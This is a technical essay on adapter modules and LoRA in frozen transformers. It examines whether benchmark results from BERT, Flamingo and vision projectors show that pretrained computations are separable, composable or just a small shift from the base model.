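# Adapter modules in frozen transformers, and what they show about whether pretrained computations are separable

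## How adapters are added to a frozen transformer, and what separability would mean

An adapter is a small neural network that engineers insert into a large pretrained one to fit it to a new task. Training changes the adapter and leaves the large model's weights unchanged. The technique started in image recognition in 2017 and came to language models in 2019. It has since grown into a family of methods, and the best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

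Full fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, trains all of the model's weights further on the new data. It works well but produces a complete new model for every task. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) compared it with adapters on the larger version of BERT, a text model of 330 million weights that Google had released the year before. They used GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging grammaticality or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning scored 80.4 on average and needed nine times BERT's parameters to cover the nine tasks, while adapters scored 80.0 and needed 1.3 times BERT's parameters.

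There are several possible explanations for how adapters with so few new weights come within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning. BERT may already have contained reusable parts that the adapters only had to activate. Most tasks may need only a small shift in the vectors passing through the model. Or each adapter may change what the later layers do with their input, in which case the old computation has not survived as a set of separate pieces. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing exactly where an adapter sits and what passes through it.

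### The layer an adapter goes into

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers; in the larger BERT, $d$ is 1024. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer has two sublayers.

The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token it forms a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens around it:

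$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are the token vectors multiplied by three learned matrices, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$. Matching queries against keys gives the weights used to average the values. Several such heads run in parallel, and a fourth matrix, $W_o$, projects their combined output back to $d$ numbers. The feed-forward sublayer (or MLP) processes each position separately. It computes $\text{ReLU}(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the intermediate vector is usually four times as wide as $x$.

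A skip connection around each sublayer adds the sublayer's input to its output, so the attention half of a layer produces $x + \text{Attn}(x)$ and the feed-forward half works the same way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. On their account, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the sublayers have added so far, and it does no processing itself. Each sublayer reads from the stream with one linear projection and writes to it with another.

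This picture leaves out layer normalisation, which centres a vector, divides it by its standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts ($2d$ parameters in all). GPT-style models normalise a copy of the stream before each sublayer, so the stream remains a plain sum. BERT normalises after each addition, $\text{LN}(x + \text{Attn}(x))$, which rescales the stream at every step. Elhage and colleagues leave the operation out because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to analyse toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward sublayers. But the scaling depends on everything in the stream, so a part that writes a large vector shrinks every other part's contribution to the next sublayer's input.

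Pretraining sets all these weights using large amounts of unlabelled text, in BERT's case mostly by predicting hidden words. To use BERT as a classifier, one then attaches a small linear layer to the final vector of a special first token.

### The bottleneck adapter, step by step

Houlsby and colleagues write the pretrained network as a function $\phi_w(x)$ with weights $w$. They define a new network $\psi_{w,v}(x)$ that keeps $w$ and adds new weights $v$ throughout its interior. They train only $v$, starting from a value $v_0$ where $\psi_{w,v_0}(x) \approx \phi_w(x)$. Another low-compute way to reuse the pretrained network is to train a new function only on its output, giving $\chi_v(\phi_w(x))$.

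Each new module takes a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, projects it down to $m$ numbers with a matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, projects back up to $d$ with a matrix $W_{\text{up}}$, and adds the result to $h$. In the notation of He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, and leaving out the biases:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

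The bottleneck adapter is named for its narrow middle, which also limits what the module can do. With $m = 64$, the correction is always a linear combination of the same 64 vectors, the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$, and the input affects only the coefficients.

Every transformer layer receives two of these modules, one per sublayer. Each sits after the sublayer's last projection, where the vector has $d$ numbers again, and before the skip connection adds the stream back in. Writing $a$ for the output of attention, the first half of a BERT layer becomes

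$$\text{LN}\big(x + a + f(aW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}\big)$$

The sum now has three terms: the stream $x$, the sublayer's output $a$, and the adapter's correction. The correction depends on $a$ alone, so the adapter can respond to $x$ only through what attention has passed on. The second adapter corrects the feed-forward output in the same way. But the feed-forward sublayer, like every sublayer above it, receives input that the first adapter has altered, so its activations change even though its weights are frozen.

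Training starts close to the unmodified network because Houlsby and colleagues draw the adapter weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, cut off at two standard deviations. If the entries of $h$ are about 1 in size, $d$ is 1024, $m$ is 64 and $f$ is ReLU, the initial correction to each entry is roughly 0.014, or 1.4%. The correction passes through two random matrices, so it grows with the square of the standard deviation, and weights drawn with standard deviation 1 would produce a correction over a hundred times larger than $h$. Consistent with this, when they varied the scale between $10^{-7}$ and 1, results held steady below 0.01 and got worse when the scale was too large. If both matrices started at exactly zero, only the final bias would ever learn, because a zero $W_{\text{up}}$ blocks the gradient to $W_{\text{down}}$, and $W_{\text{up}}$ gets no gradient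 while its input is zero.

### How training reaches an adapter through frozen layers

Suppose an adapter sits in layer 5 of 24. To improve it, the optimiser must know how a small change in its output would alter the loss, and that change reaches the loss only by way of layers 6 to 24. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, spell this out for a simple chain of layers $a_{i+1} = \sigma_i(W_i a_i + b_i)$. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_i$, the chain rule gives

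$$g_{i+1} = g_{i+2}\,\sigma'_{i+1}\,W_{i+1}$$

Freezing a layer stops the optimiser from updating its weights, but the weights $W_{i+1}$ still appear in this product and multiply the gradients passed back to earlier layers. The adapter in layer 5 therefore learns whatever correction lowers the loss after passing through these particular later layers.

Training adapters requires keeping the derivative terms $\sigma'$ of the frozen layers in memory. Sung and colleagues calculate that adapter-type methods can therefore save at most half of the memory that backpropagation takes, and they measured a saving of 26% compared with full fine-tuning. Their alternative, ladder side-tuning, saved 69%. It trains a small separate network that takes the frozen model's intermediate activations as input and makes the predictions itself, so no gradient has to pass through the frozen model.

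Passing gradients through the frozen model still adds memory and computation in newer models. In *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025) compared ladders with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, and found that the ladder roughly halved peak memory. For a model with $N$ frozen parameters and $n$ trainable ones, they estimated $6(N+n)$ operations per token for QLoRA and $2N+6n$ for the ladder. The QLoRA figure looks a little high, since a frozen matrix has to pass a gradient on but needs none of its own, which would make the total about $4N+6n$. The ladder uses much less computation on either estimate.

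### What else trains, and how many parameters it takes

The original recipe does not keep the transformer completely frozen. Alongside the adapters, Houlsby and colleagues train new layer-normalisation parameters and a final classifier for each task. They also tried training the layer-normalisation parameters without any adapters. The smaller BERT has about 40,000 of these parameters, and training them alone lowered performance by roughly 3.5% on CoLA, which tests grammaticality, and 4% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They call this poor performance, and it is poor compared with adapters. Still, it shows that a very small adjustment to the scale and offset of the stream already performs fairly well, so we can't credit the whole result of "adapter tuning" to the adapters.

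Implementations differ in which parameters they train. *AdapterHub* (Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues, 2020) describes a software framework that trains the adapter weights and the prediction head and keeps the pretrained weights fixed. *Adapters* (Poth, Sterz and colleagues, 2023) defines the trainable set more broadly, so that it may consist of new parameters or a subset of the pretrained ones. Scores from different papers may therefore come from models with different parameters frozen.

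The parameter count is easy to check. One adapter has two matrices of $m \times d$ numbers, a bias of $m$ and a bias of $d$, which makes $2md + d + m$. (Houlsby and colleagues give this as the number added per layer, but it counts one module and each layer has two.) For $d = 1024$ and $m = 64$:

$$2 \cdot 64 \cdot 1024 + 1024 + 64 = 132{,}160$$

With two adapters in each of the 24 layers, the 48 adapters have 6,343,680 parameters in total, or 1.9% of BERT's 330 million. Retraining the layer-normalisation parameters adds only about 100,000 to the number trained. Houlsby and colleagues report 2.1%, probably because they left BERT's table of token vectors out of the total. The 24 layers alone hold about 302 million weights, and 6.3 million is 2.1% of that. With the adapter size fixed at 64, the GLUE average was 79.6. The 80.0 average comes from choosing the best of three sizes (8, 64 or 256)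 for each task.

### What each variant reads and where it writes

The idea of a trainable module that starts as the identity came from computer vision. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) wanted one image network to handle ten different kinds of picture, including photographs of aircraft, handwritten characters and house numbers. They added modules to a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections. Each module computes $x + \alpha * x$, where $\alpha$ is a bank of $1 \times 1$ filters, i.e. a square matrix applied separately at every pixel. When $\alpha = 0$, the module outputs its input unchanged, so the network computes exactly what it did without the module. They also gave each domain some normalisation parameters of its own, as was later done with BERT.

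These early modules had no nonlinearity and no bottleneck. They were small only relative to the surrounding $3 \times 3$ filters, which have nine times as many weights. A transformer has no such filters, and a full $1024 \times 1024$ matrix in each of the 48 places would add some 50 million parameters, about 15% of BERT. Transformer adapters use a bottleneck to avoid adding that many.

A year later the same three authors compared two ways of attaching the module. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018), in *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, call them series and parallel. A series module reads the output of the frozen filters. A parallel one reads their input and adds its own output beside theirs, and this did better across the board. If one writes the frozen operation as a single matrix $W$, the difference is plain:

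$$\text{series: } xW(I+\alpha) = x(W + W\alpha) \qquad\qquad \text{parallel: } x(W+\alpha)$$

Series and parallel adapters both amount to a change in the weights. In the series case the change is $W\alpha$, so the module cannot use any information about $x$ that $W$ discards. The parallel module does not have this limit. What a series adapter can achieve therefore depends on what information the frozen part before it preserves, as well as on the frozen parts after it.

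In transformers, the advantage was less clear at first. Houlsby and colleagues tried adapters in parallel with BERT's main layers and found that they worked about as well as their standard design. Junxian He and colleagues later included the parallel form in a general scheme, in which every method of this type computes a vector $\Delta h$ and adds it to some hidden vector $h$. The methods differ in how they compute $\Delta h$, what they compute it from, and where they add it. The table shows four cases, where $F$ is a whole frozen sublayer, $x$ is its input, $z$ is the output of a whole layer, and $W_0$ is a single frozen matrix.

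| Kind | Formula | Reads | Writes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential adapter | $h = F(x)$, then $h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$ | the sublayer's output | that same output, before the skip connection |
| Parallel adapter | $h \leftarrow F(x) + f(xW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$ | the sublayer's input | the sublayer's output |
| Post-layer adapter | $z \leftarrow z + f(\text{LN}(z)W_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$ | the residual stream after a whole layer | the residual stream |
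| LoRA | $h \leftarrow xW_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,xW_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$ | the input of one weight matrix | the output of that matrix |

A parallel adapter beside a feed-forward sublayer is in effect a few extra hidden units. Attention gathers information from other positions, but a parallel adapter beside it receives only the vector at its own position, so it cannot correct for attention gathering the wrong information on a particular input. A sequential adapter at the same sublayer does receive what attention gathered.

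The post-layer form comes from machine translation. *Simple, Scalable Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) puts one adapter after every complete layer, with its own layer normalisation at the input. A later grid search in *AdapterFusion* (2020) also favoured a single adapter, placed after the feed-forward sublayer, over the pair that Houlsby and colleagues use. The search covered positions, numbers of adapters, normalisations, bottleneck sizes and nonlinearities on three tasks. An adapter in the post-layer position receives the stream after the sublayers' outputs have been combined, so if it works well, that success can't be attributed to either sublayer in particular.

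In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) keep a weight matrix frozen and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. The output is $h = W_0x + BAx$, with the second term scaled by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a constant. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so the added term is initially zero but training can still proceed. Most of their experiments apply this only to the query and value matrices, $W_q$ and $W_v$, which affect the residual stream differently. A change to the values passes linearly through the attention weights and $W_o$, whereas a change to the queries alters the attention weights themselves through the softmax and leaves no separate vector in the stream that can be identified as LoRA's contribution.

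Because LoRA has no nonlinearity, the product of its two matrices can be added to the frozen matrix after training, and the model then runs at its original speed. Rebuffi and colleagues had already noticed that their linear modules could be merged in this way, and that a parallel change is easy to subtract while a series change is hard to undo. They also compressed their parallel matrices into low-rank products, but only after training them at full size. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged, so it stays in the network as extra depth. Hu and colleagues found that this slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% on single short inputs.

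### Extensibility, separability and composability

Houlsby and colleagues call their models extensible, and they are in the sense that one can train new parts into a model without changing its old weights. Adding a tenth task therefore cannot damage performance on the first nine. People often make two stronger claims alongside this one. Separability means that the effect of one part stays the same when other parts change or disappear. Composability means that parts trained separately work together without further training.

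Separability has a simple measure. Let $y(\cdot)$ be the model's output with a given set of parts switched on. The interaction of parts $A$ and $B$ is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their single effects:

$$I(A,B) = y(A,B) - y(A) - y(B) + y(\text{neither})$$

If the two are separable, $I$ is zero.

A toy model shows how far apart the three claims are. Let the residual stream be a single number, equal to 1 after some layer. Two teams train one adapter each, for two tasks that both require an output of 1 where the unmodified model gives 0. Both teams end up with an adapter that adds 2 to the stream. A frozen later part turns the stream value $s$ into the output. Here are three versions of that frozen part, with the same two adapters every time:

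| Frozen later part | Neither | $A$ | $B$ | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\text{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-3) + \text{ReLU}(s-4)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| $(s-1)/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \text{ReLU}(s-3)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first version is an ordinary feed-forward network with three hidden units, whose output peaks at $s = 3$ and falls to zero on either side. Each adapter works perfectly on its own, and removing both restores the original model, so extensibility holds. With both in place, the stream overshoots the peak and the output is 0. Adapter $A$ raises the output by 1 when alone but lowers it by 1 when $B$ is present, so the adapters are far from separable and do not compose.

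In the second version, the frozen part is linear. The adapters are now exactly separable, but they still don't compose, because their joint output is 2 and both tasks require 1. In the third, the output levels off, so the adapters interact, but both tasks get the correct output. Separability and composability therefore don't imply each other, and extensibility, which holds in all three versions, implies neither.

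This can happen in many places in a real transformer, since ReLU, softmax and layer normalisation are all nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of an attention sublayer act independently, each adding its own output to the residual stream. But the effect of those outputs depends on the nonlinear components that take the sum as input.

The literature sometimes moves from the claim that separately trained adapters do not interact to the claim that they can be combined. Houlsby and colleagues note that the tasks do not interact, which is true because only one task's adapters are in the network at a time. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that, because the surrounding weights are fixed, an adapter is "forced to learn an output representation compatible with the subsequent layer", and they conclude that one can stack or swap adapters at will. An adapter whose output the next layer could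 not use would indeed have a high loss, but the loss does not account for other tasks' adapters, which were absent during training. In the toy model, both adapters are compatible with the frozen part that follows them, yet each stops the other from working. Pfeiffer and colleagues do cite earlier work that successfully combined separately trained language and task adapters. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers particular pairs, and the architecture does not guarantee the same result for others.

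Saying that adapters "work together" also requires specifying how they are combined. Poth and colleagues' software offers several methods, including feeding one adapter's output into the next, averaging outputs, and fusing adapters through an additional layer. The fusion layer must be trained, so a good result with it does not show composability in the sense used here.

### Why a result about adapters need not be a result about sublayers

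The three claims can apply to the adapters of different tasks, to the 48 adapters that serve one task, or to the pretrained attention and feed-forward sublayers. Experiments with adapters mostly concern the adapters themselves, but whether a pretrained model's computations are separable is a question about the sublayers. Using these experiments to answer it requires a further argument.

In the toy model, each adapter succeeds on its own in all three rows, even though the frozen part differs from row to row. Good performance by single adapters therefore doesn't show whether a network's parts interact strongly or not at all, because gradient descent only has to find a correction that works in the network as it stands.

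If an adapter works especially well beside a certain sublayer, that doesn't necessarily mean the sublayer does the relevant computation. *Towards Optimal Adapter Placement for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2024) describes training a single parallel adapter at each of the 24 possible positions in one pretrained transformer, on several image tasks. The early layers were the best position for reading house numbers but the worst for counting objects in a scene. The pretrained sublayers were identical in both cases, so the best position cannot depend on the sublayer alone. It may be where the adapter can most easily make a useful correction for the task.

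Ladders read the frozen model's activations without changing them, whereas QLoRA changes the activations of the layers it is added to. Their results can still be close. On the competition problems of MATH-500, Zheng and colleagues report 61.2% for an unmodified model of about 7 billion parameters, 70.4% after QLoRA and 68.9% after ladder training, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. Two methods can therefore score nearly the same while having very different effects on the pretrained computation.

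## The case that adapters reveal reusable modules

Adapters may work well because a pretrained model already consists of general-purpose parts. Pretraining might produce one part that finds the subject of a sentence, for example, and another that detects negation. A new task would require some of these parts and not much else, and the adapter would only have to send them the right input and use their output.

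Adapter training leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, yet the same weights serve dozens of unrelated tasks. Proponents of the modular view argue that the few weights added for each task can't perform most of the computation, so the frozen weights must perform it. They conclude that, since the frozen weights do this for every task, their computations must be general parts that new parts can use.

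### What the proponents claim

The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023) treats a module as a tightly connected component that does one job wherever that job comes up. On its account, an adapter stores knowledge about its task, which combines with the base model's "general-purpose" knowledge. The survey represents every adapted sublayer as the sum of the frozen sublayer's output and a new term, which is the form parallel adapters already have. According to the survey, a parallel adapter and its sublayer need to agree only on the size of their inputs and outputs. Such a sum leaves the old computation intact, because the frozen sublayer still produces the same output for any given input.

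Pfeiffer and colleagues in effect argue that adapters are compatible because they all have to fit the same frozen layers. Their main evidence is a method for transferring tasks between languages. They train a language adapter on plain text, train a task adapter on top of it using labelled examples in that language, and then swap in an adapter for a different language. Ruder and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, which has no labelled data for grammatical parsing, but whose language adapter can still be combined with a parsing adapter trained on another language. If each adapter worked only with the exact activations it was trained on, such a swap should fail.

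Houlsby and colleagues come closest to a claim about the pretrained layers themselves. Their intuition is that lower layers extract simple features that tasks share, while higher layers build features specific to each task. In one experiment that fits this intuition, they froze the lower layers of the smaller BERT and retrained only the top few on 17 classification tasks, choosing the number of layers separately for each task. This scored 74.0 on average, against 73.7 for retraining everything, and trained only 53% of the weights. A good part of BERT is evidently reusable without change, at least when the layers above it are retrained.

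Proponents claim less about the base model than the argument above requires. *Modular Deep Learning*, a web summary of the survey of the same name, calls large pretrained models "monoliths", and the survey describes adapters as a way to modularise dense models after pretraining. Research reviewed in the survey finds that groups of neurons in ordinary networks do specialise, but that a network tends not to reuse these groups for similar subtasks or combine them for harder ones. Ruder and colleagues therefore locate the modularity in the added parts, and inferring reusable modules inside BERT goes beyond what they wrote.

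Even the adapters are modular only in some respects. In *PEFT-Ref*, Sabry and Belz (2023) count a component as more modular if its parts are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to everything else. Bottleneck adapters meet the first condition but not the second, since each one reads and writes all $d$ coordinates of the hidden vector.

### The founding evidence

After GLUE, Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on the same 17 tasks, which include sorting newsgroup posts, spotting spam text messages and classifying political messages. Their results tables give these averages:

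| Tasks | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Trained per task with adapters | Total parameters with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 GLUE tasks, larger BERT | 80.4 | 80.0 | 3.6% | 1.3 × BERT |
| 17 further tasks, smaller BERT | 73.7 | 73.3 | 1.14% | 1.19 × BERT |

Some abstracts give the GLUE gap as 0.4% and others as 0.8%. The full results contain both gaps, and the 0.8% gap is for adapters of a fixed size, which scored 79.6.

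The result held up when Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight GLUE tasks with the smaller BERT, averaging over three runs. The mean score was 83.1 for full fine-tuning, 83.3 with one adapter per layer and 83.6 with two. The adapters' lead comes from RTE, the smallest dataset, where full fine-tuning scored 66.2, one adapter per layer scored 70.8 and two scored 69.8.

The 17 further tasks provide little evidence about BERT's computations, because models without BERT did almost as well as adapters and full fine-tuning. Houlsby and colleagues ran an automated search for such models, trying more than 10,000 per task on average, and the best ones averaged 72.7 across the tasks. Fully fine-tuned BERT averaged only about 1.0 point higher, and BERT with adapters 0.6 points higher. The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning also varied widely by task. Adapters did better on eight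 of the 17, and their results ranged from 5.2 points ahead on political messages to 4.2 points behind on spam.

Question answering provides better evidence. In SQuAD, the model finds the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question, and the F1 score measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one. Full fine-tuning reached 90.7, and adapters of size 64 reached 90.4. Adapters of size 2 still reached 89.9, with only 0.1% of the parameters trained. Apart from a constant offset, an adapter that small can only add a mixture of two fixed vectors to a sublayer's output. Together, these adapters can't contain a system for reading comprehension, so most of the computation that finds the answer must already be in the frozen weights.

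Adapters show that much of the computation a new task needs is already in the frozen weights, but they don't show that it is in separate, general parts of those weights. The argument for reuse rests on three premises, which are that adapters have few parameters, that the pretrained weights never change, and that many tasks share them. The last two add little. Ruder and colleagues describe supermasks, which leave a network's random weights unchanged and learn only which connections to switch off. Such networks perform above chance, and different masks can adapt the same random weights to different tasks, even though those weights contain no learned computations to reuse. However, a mask involves one choice per weight, which is far more than the number of parameters an adapter trains. The argument for reuse therefore depends almost entirely on how few parameters adapters have.

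### Why adapters have "perfect memory"

Houlsby and colleagues say that their model has "perfect memory" of earlier tasks. Reloading an earlier task's saved weights gives exactly the same outputs as before. Those weights must include the task's layer-normalisation parameters and classifier as well as its adapters. If tasks shared these and each new task retrained them, the outputs for earlier tasks could change.

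A network that keeps retraining the same weights on new tasks tends to lose the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adapters prevent this because the pretrained weights and the earlier adapters stay frozen while a new adapter is trained. But this would be true however the model worked inside, so the absence of forgetting is no evidence about how pretrained computations are organised. Even if the frozen weights were random, training a new adapter would leave performance on earlier tasks unchanged, though that performance would be poor. Keeping a separate fine-tuned copy of BERT for every task also prevents forgetting, but takes more storage.

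The guarantee also depends on someone knowing which task an input belongs to, so that they can load the right adapter. It protects the original model's abilities only while the new adapter is switched off. Adapters that give language models vision provide some evidence about what happens to those abilities while an adapter is running.

### Adding vision to a frozen language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, connected a frozen image encoder to frozen language models of 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. A trainable module first condenses each image or video into 64 vectors, $X$. New blocks between the frozen language layers then bring these into the residual stream $y$:

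$$y \leftarrow y + \tanh(\alpha_1)\,\text{CrossAttn}(y, X), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \tanh(\alpha_2)\,\text{FFN}(y)$$

Cross-attention works like ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. Both gates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ start at 0, and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so the language model initially produces its original output. At that point only the gates receive a gradient, and the weights inside the blocks start to change once the gates move away from 0.

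With a few examples of a new task in its prompt, the largest model beat all earlier few-shot methods on 16 image and video tasks. On six of them, it also beat the best systems fine-tuned for the task. Freezing the language model helped. In tests with the smallest model, scored relative to the best known results on five benchmarks, the frozen version scored 70.7, and training the language model along with the new blocks lowered this to 62.7. Alayrac and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points both on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and on VQAv2, whose questions mostly don't, so the damage was not limited to stored facts. Video captioning improved slightly.

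Another variant left the language model whole, stacked the new layers on top of its output, and scored 63.1. New blocks are apparently more useful with frozen layers above them. This result is equally consistent with the blocks using what those layers already compute and with the blocks redirecting the layers to compute something else.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models, treats Flamingo as the template for adding visual adapters to a frozen language model, and says that the design works "without disturbing the pretrained language model". The pretrained weights do stay fixed, but once the gates open, every later frozen layer receives different activations. Flamingo's smallest version also adds 1.4 billion new parameters to a language model of the same size, and Alayrac and colleagues trained on about two billion captioned images as well as videos and web pages.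 The argument that the new weights are too few to perform the computation themselves therefore doesn't apply here.

Smaller adapters can also connect vision and language. Khan and Fu (2023), in *Contrastive Alignment of Vision to Language Through Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, put bottleneck adapters inside a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder and trained them to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. With 7% of the parameters trained, the system scored 75.4 at finding the caption for a picture and 64.4 at finding the picture for a caption. Training all the parameters gave 75.8 and 65.8.

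Khan and Fu then checked whether an old ability survived with the adapters running. They took a multilingual text encoder, trained it further on English captions only, and tested it in seven other languages. Adapters did better than full training in 12 of 14 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. At finding captions, their advantage over full training was 13 points in Turkish and zero in Chinese. This comparison doesn't show how much the adapters themselves reduced the encoder's multilingual ability.

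By 2026 the frozen models were far larger. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) gave vision to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training a projector with 50 million. The projector turns each image patch into a vector like those that normally represent tokens. The language model receives these vectors along with the question, and no modules are inserted between its layers. Because some questions can be answered from the text alone, they ran every test with and without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without the image and 56.8% with it. GLM-5.3, which they tested under slightly different settings, went from 41.9% to 62.9%.

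They also fitted projectors to four smaller models from the Qwen3 family, using the same image encoder, projector design and data each time. MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% with 4 billion parameters to 41.3% with 8 billion and 45.3% with 14 billion, then levelled off at 43.4% with 32 billion. Scores without the image stayed flat. Most of the rise from 4 to 14 billion must come from the frozen language model, since little else changed, and this makes the result better evidence of reuse than the BERT results.

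But this is evidence that one can reuse a language model as a whole, not that the model contains reusable parts. The visual recognition happens mostly before the input reaches the language model. A linear classifier on the projector's output already told an object from its background with a score of 0.96 out of 1, and all 78 frozen layers together added at most 0.03. The model did badly at comparing images. On tasks with several images, GLM-5.2 scored 39.6%, against 37.8% without any images, and 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer. The training data had only single images. If the frozen model had a general part for comparing things, one might have hoped that the projector could use it, but with so many unusable answers it is hard to say what failed.

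Training the projector also suppressed the language model's reasoning. In the first stage, every example answer had an empty reasoning section. Afterwards, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model included reasoning in only 19% of its MMMU-Pro answers, even with its reasoning mode switched on. Lee and colleagues needed a second stage of training, again on the projector alone, to bring the reasoning back. The language model's weights never changed, so an adapter can keep a model from using an ability that is still fully present in its frozen weights.

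### What the view predicts

These results establish extensibility, since researchers have added tasks, languages and images to frozen models without changing the old weights, and the extended models work well. They don't establish separability, because the researchers didn't switch parts on and off to measure how they interact. On composability, the vision systems join separately trained parts, but only through a newly trained connection. When Khan and Fu paired their two encoders without any further training, retrieval scores were 0.8 and 1.3, close to chance. Swapping language adapters is evidence of composability, but only among those adapters.

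If the model contains reusable parts, removing components should have local effects. Removing the adapters from one layer should lower performance only by the amount they contribute, and removing them from two layers should lower it by the sum of the two separate drops. Removing a frozen sublayer should hurt only the tasks that use it.

Adapters trained on different tasks should also work together without further training, each having the same effect as it does alone, because their outputs are all in the format that the frozen layers take as input. Pfeiffer and colleagues expect roughly this when they describe adapters as modular and non-interfering.

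It is less clear what should happen when the base model changes. Pfeiffer and colleagues state that an adapter is compatible only with the model it was trained in. This is consistent with reusable modules, since an adapter may depend on how its own model represents the modules' inputs and outputs. Still, an adapter should keep working after light further training of its base model if that training leaves the modules intact. And if two models have both learned a general module for negation, an adapter that uses it in one should work in the other after a suitable conversion of the vectors. In one discouraging early attempt at conversion, Lee and colleagues fitted the best linear map, with an offset, from the token vectors of a Kimi model to those of Qwen3 models, and the remaining squared error was 77% to 89% of the vectors' squared length. Token vectors are only the input to the first layer,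 though, and the match could be better in later layers.

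## The case that adapters only apply a small shift

The frozen weights perform most of the computation in an adapted model, and pretraining may leave the model so close to solving most language tasks that almost any small correction is enough. An adapter's score would then measure how close the model already was, and it could be just as high if the frozen computation couldn't be separated into reusable parts.

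This would explain why the details of an adapter matter so little. In BERT, making an adapter parallel, shrinking it to size 2 or retraining only the layer normalisation instead lowered scores by at most a few points. If a good solution is close to the pretrained model and can be reached in many ways, the choice of method should hardly matter.

The unmodified model can do poorly on a task, so "close" has to mean that a small change inside the model produces a large change in what it does. When Hu and colleagues put six worked examples of MNLI in the prompt of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, it scored 40.6%, where guessing among the three possible answers gives about 33%. Full fine-tuning reached 89.5%, LoRA 91.7%, and training only the bias vectors 91.0%. "Small" could mean that the change involves few trained numbers, is small in magnitude compared with what it modifies,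 or is the same for every input, and none of these guarantees the others.

### Intrinsic dimension and low rank

The small-shift view goes back to a measurement from 2020. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many free numbers a task really needs. They put all $D$ weights of a pretrained model into one long vector $\theta_0^D$, trained only $d$ new numbers $\theta^d$, and used a fixed random projection $P$ to turn these into a change to all the weights:

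$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

Setting $\theta^d = 0$ gives the pretrained model. They repeated the training for many values of $d$ to find $d_{90}$, the smallest value that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, for example, the threshold is 76.5%. These are their estimates for two tasks that ask whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with better pretraining.

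| Model | $d_{90}$ on MRPC | $d_{90}$ on QQP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller BERT | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| Larger BERT | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 896 | 896 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 207 | 774 |

The larger RoBERTa has 355 million weights, so 207 is a very low number. In three dimensions, a random line almost always misses another line but usually meets a plane. Similarly, for a random 207-dimensional slice of a 355-million-dimensional space to contain a good solution, the good solutions must extend in nearly all of the other directions. $d_{90}$ therefore counts, very roughly, the constraints the task places on the weights. Because the directions are random, they don't target any particular part of the model, which is some evidence against the idea that an adapter must connect to the right module.

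Pretraining lowers $d_{90}$. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained the smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, even though pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended to have a lower $d_{90}$. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as learning a compression scheme that can describe a new task in less than a kilobyte. They also derive a bound on how far test error can exceed training error. The bound grows as $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ training examples and does not depend on $D$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same kind of argument to reasoning training.

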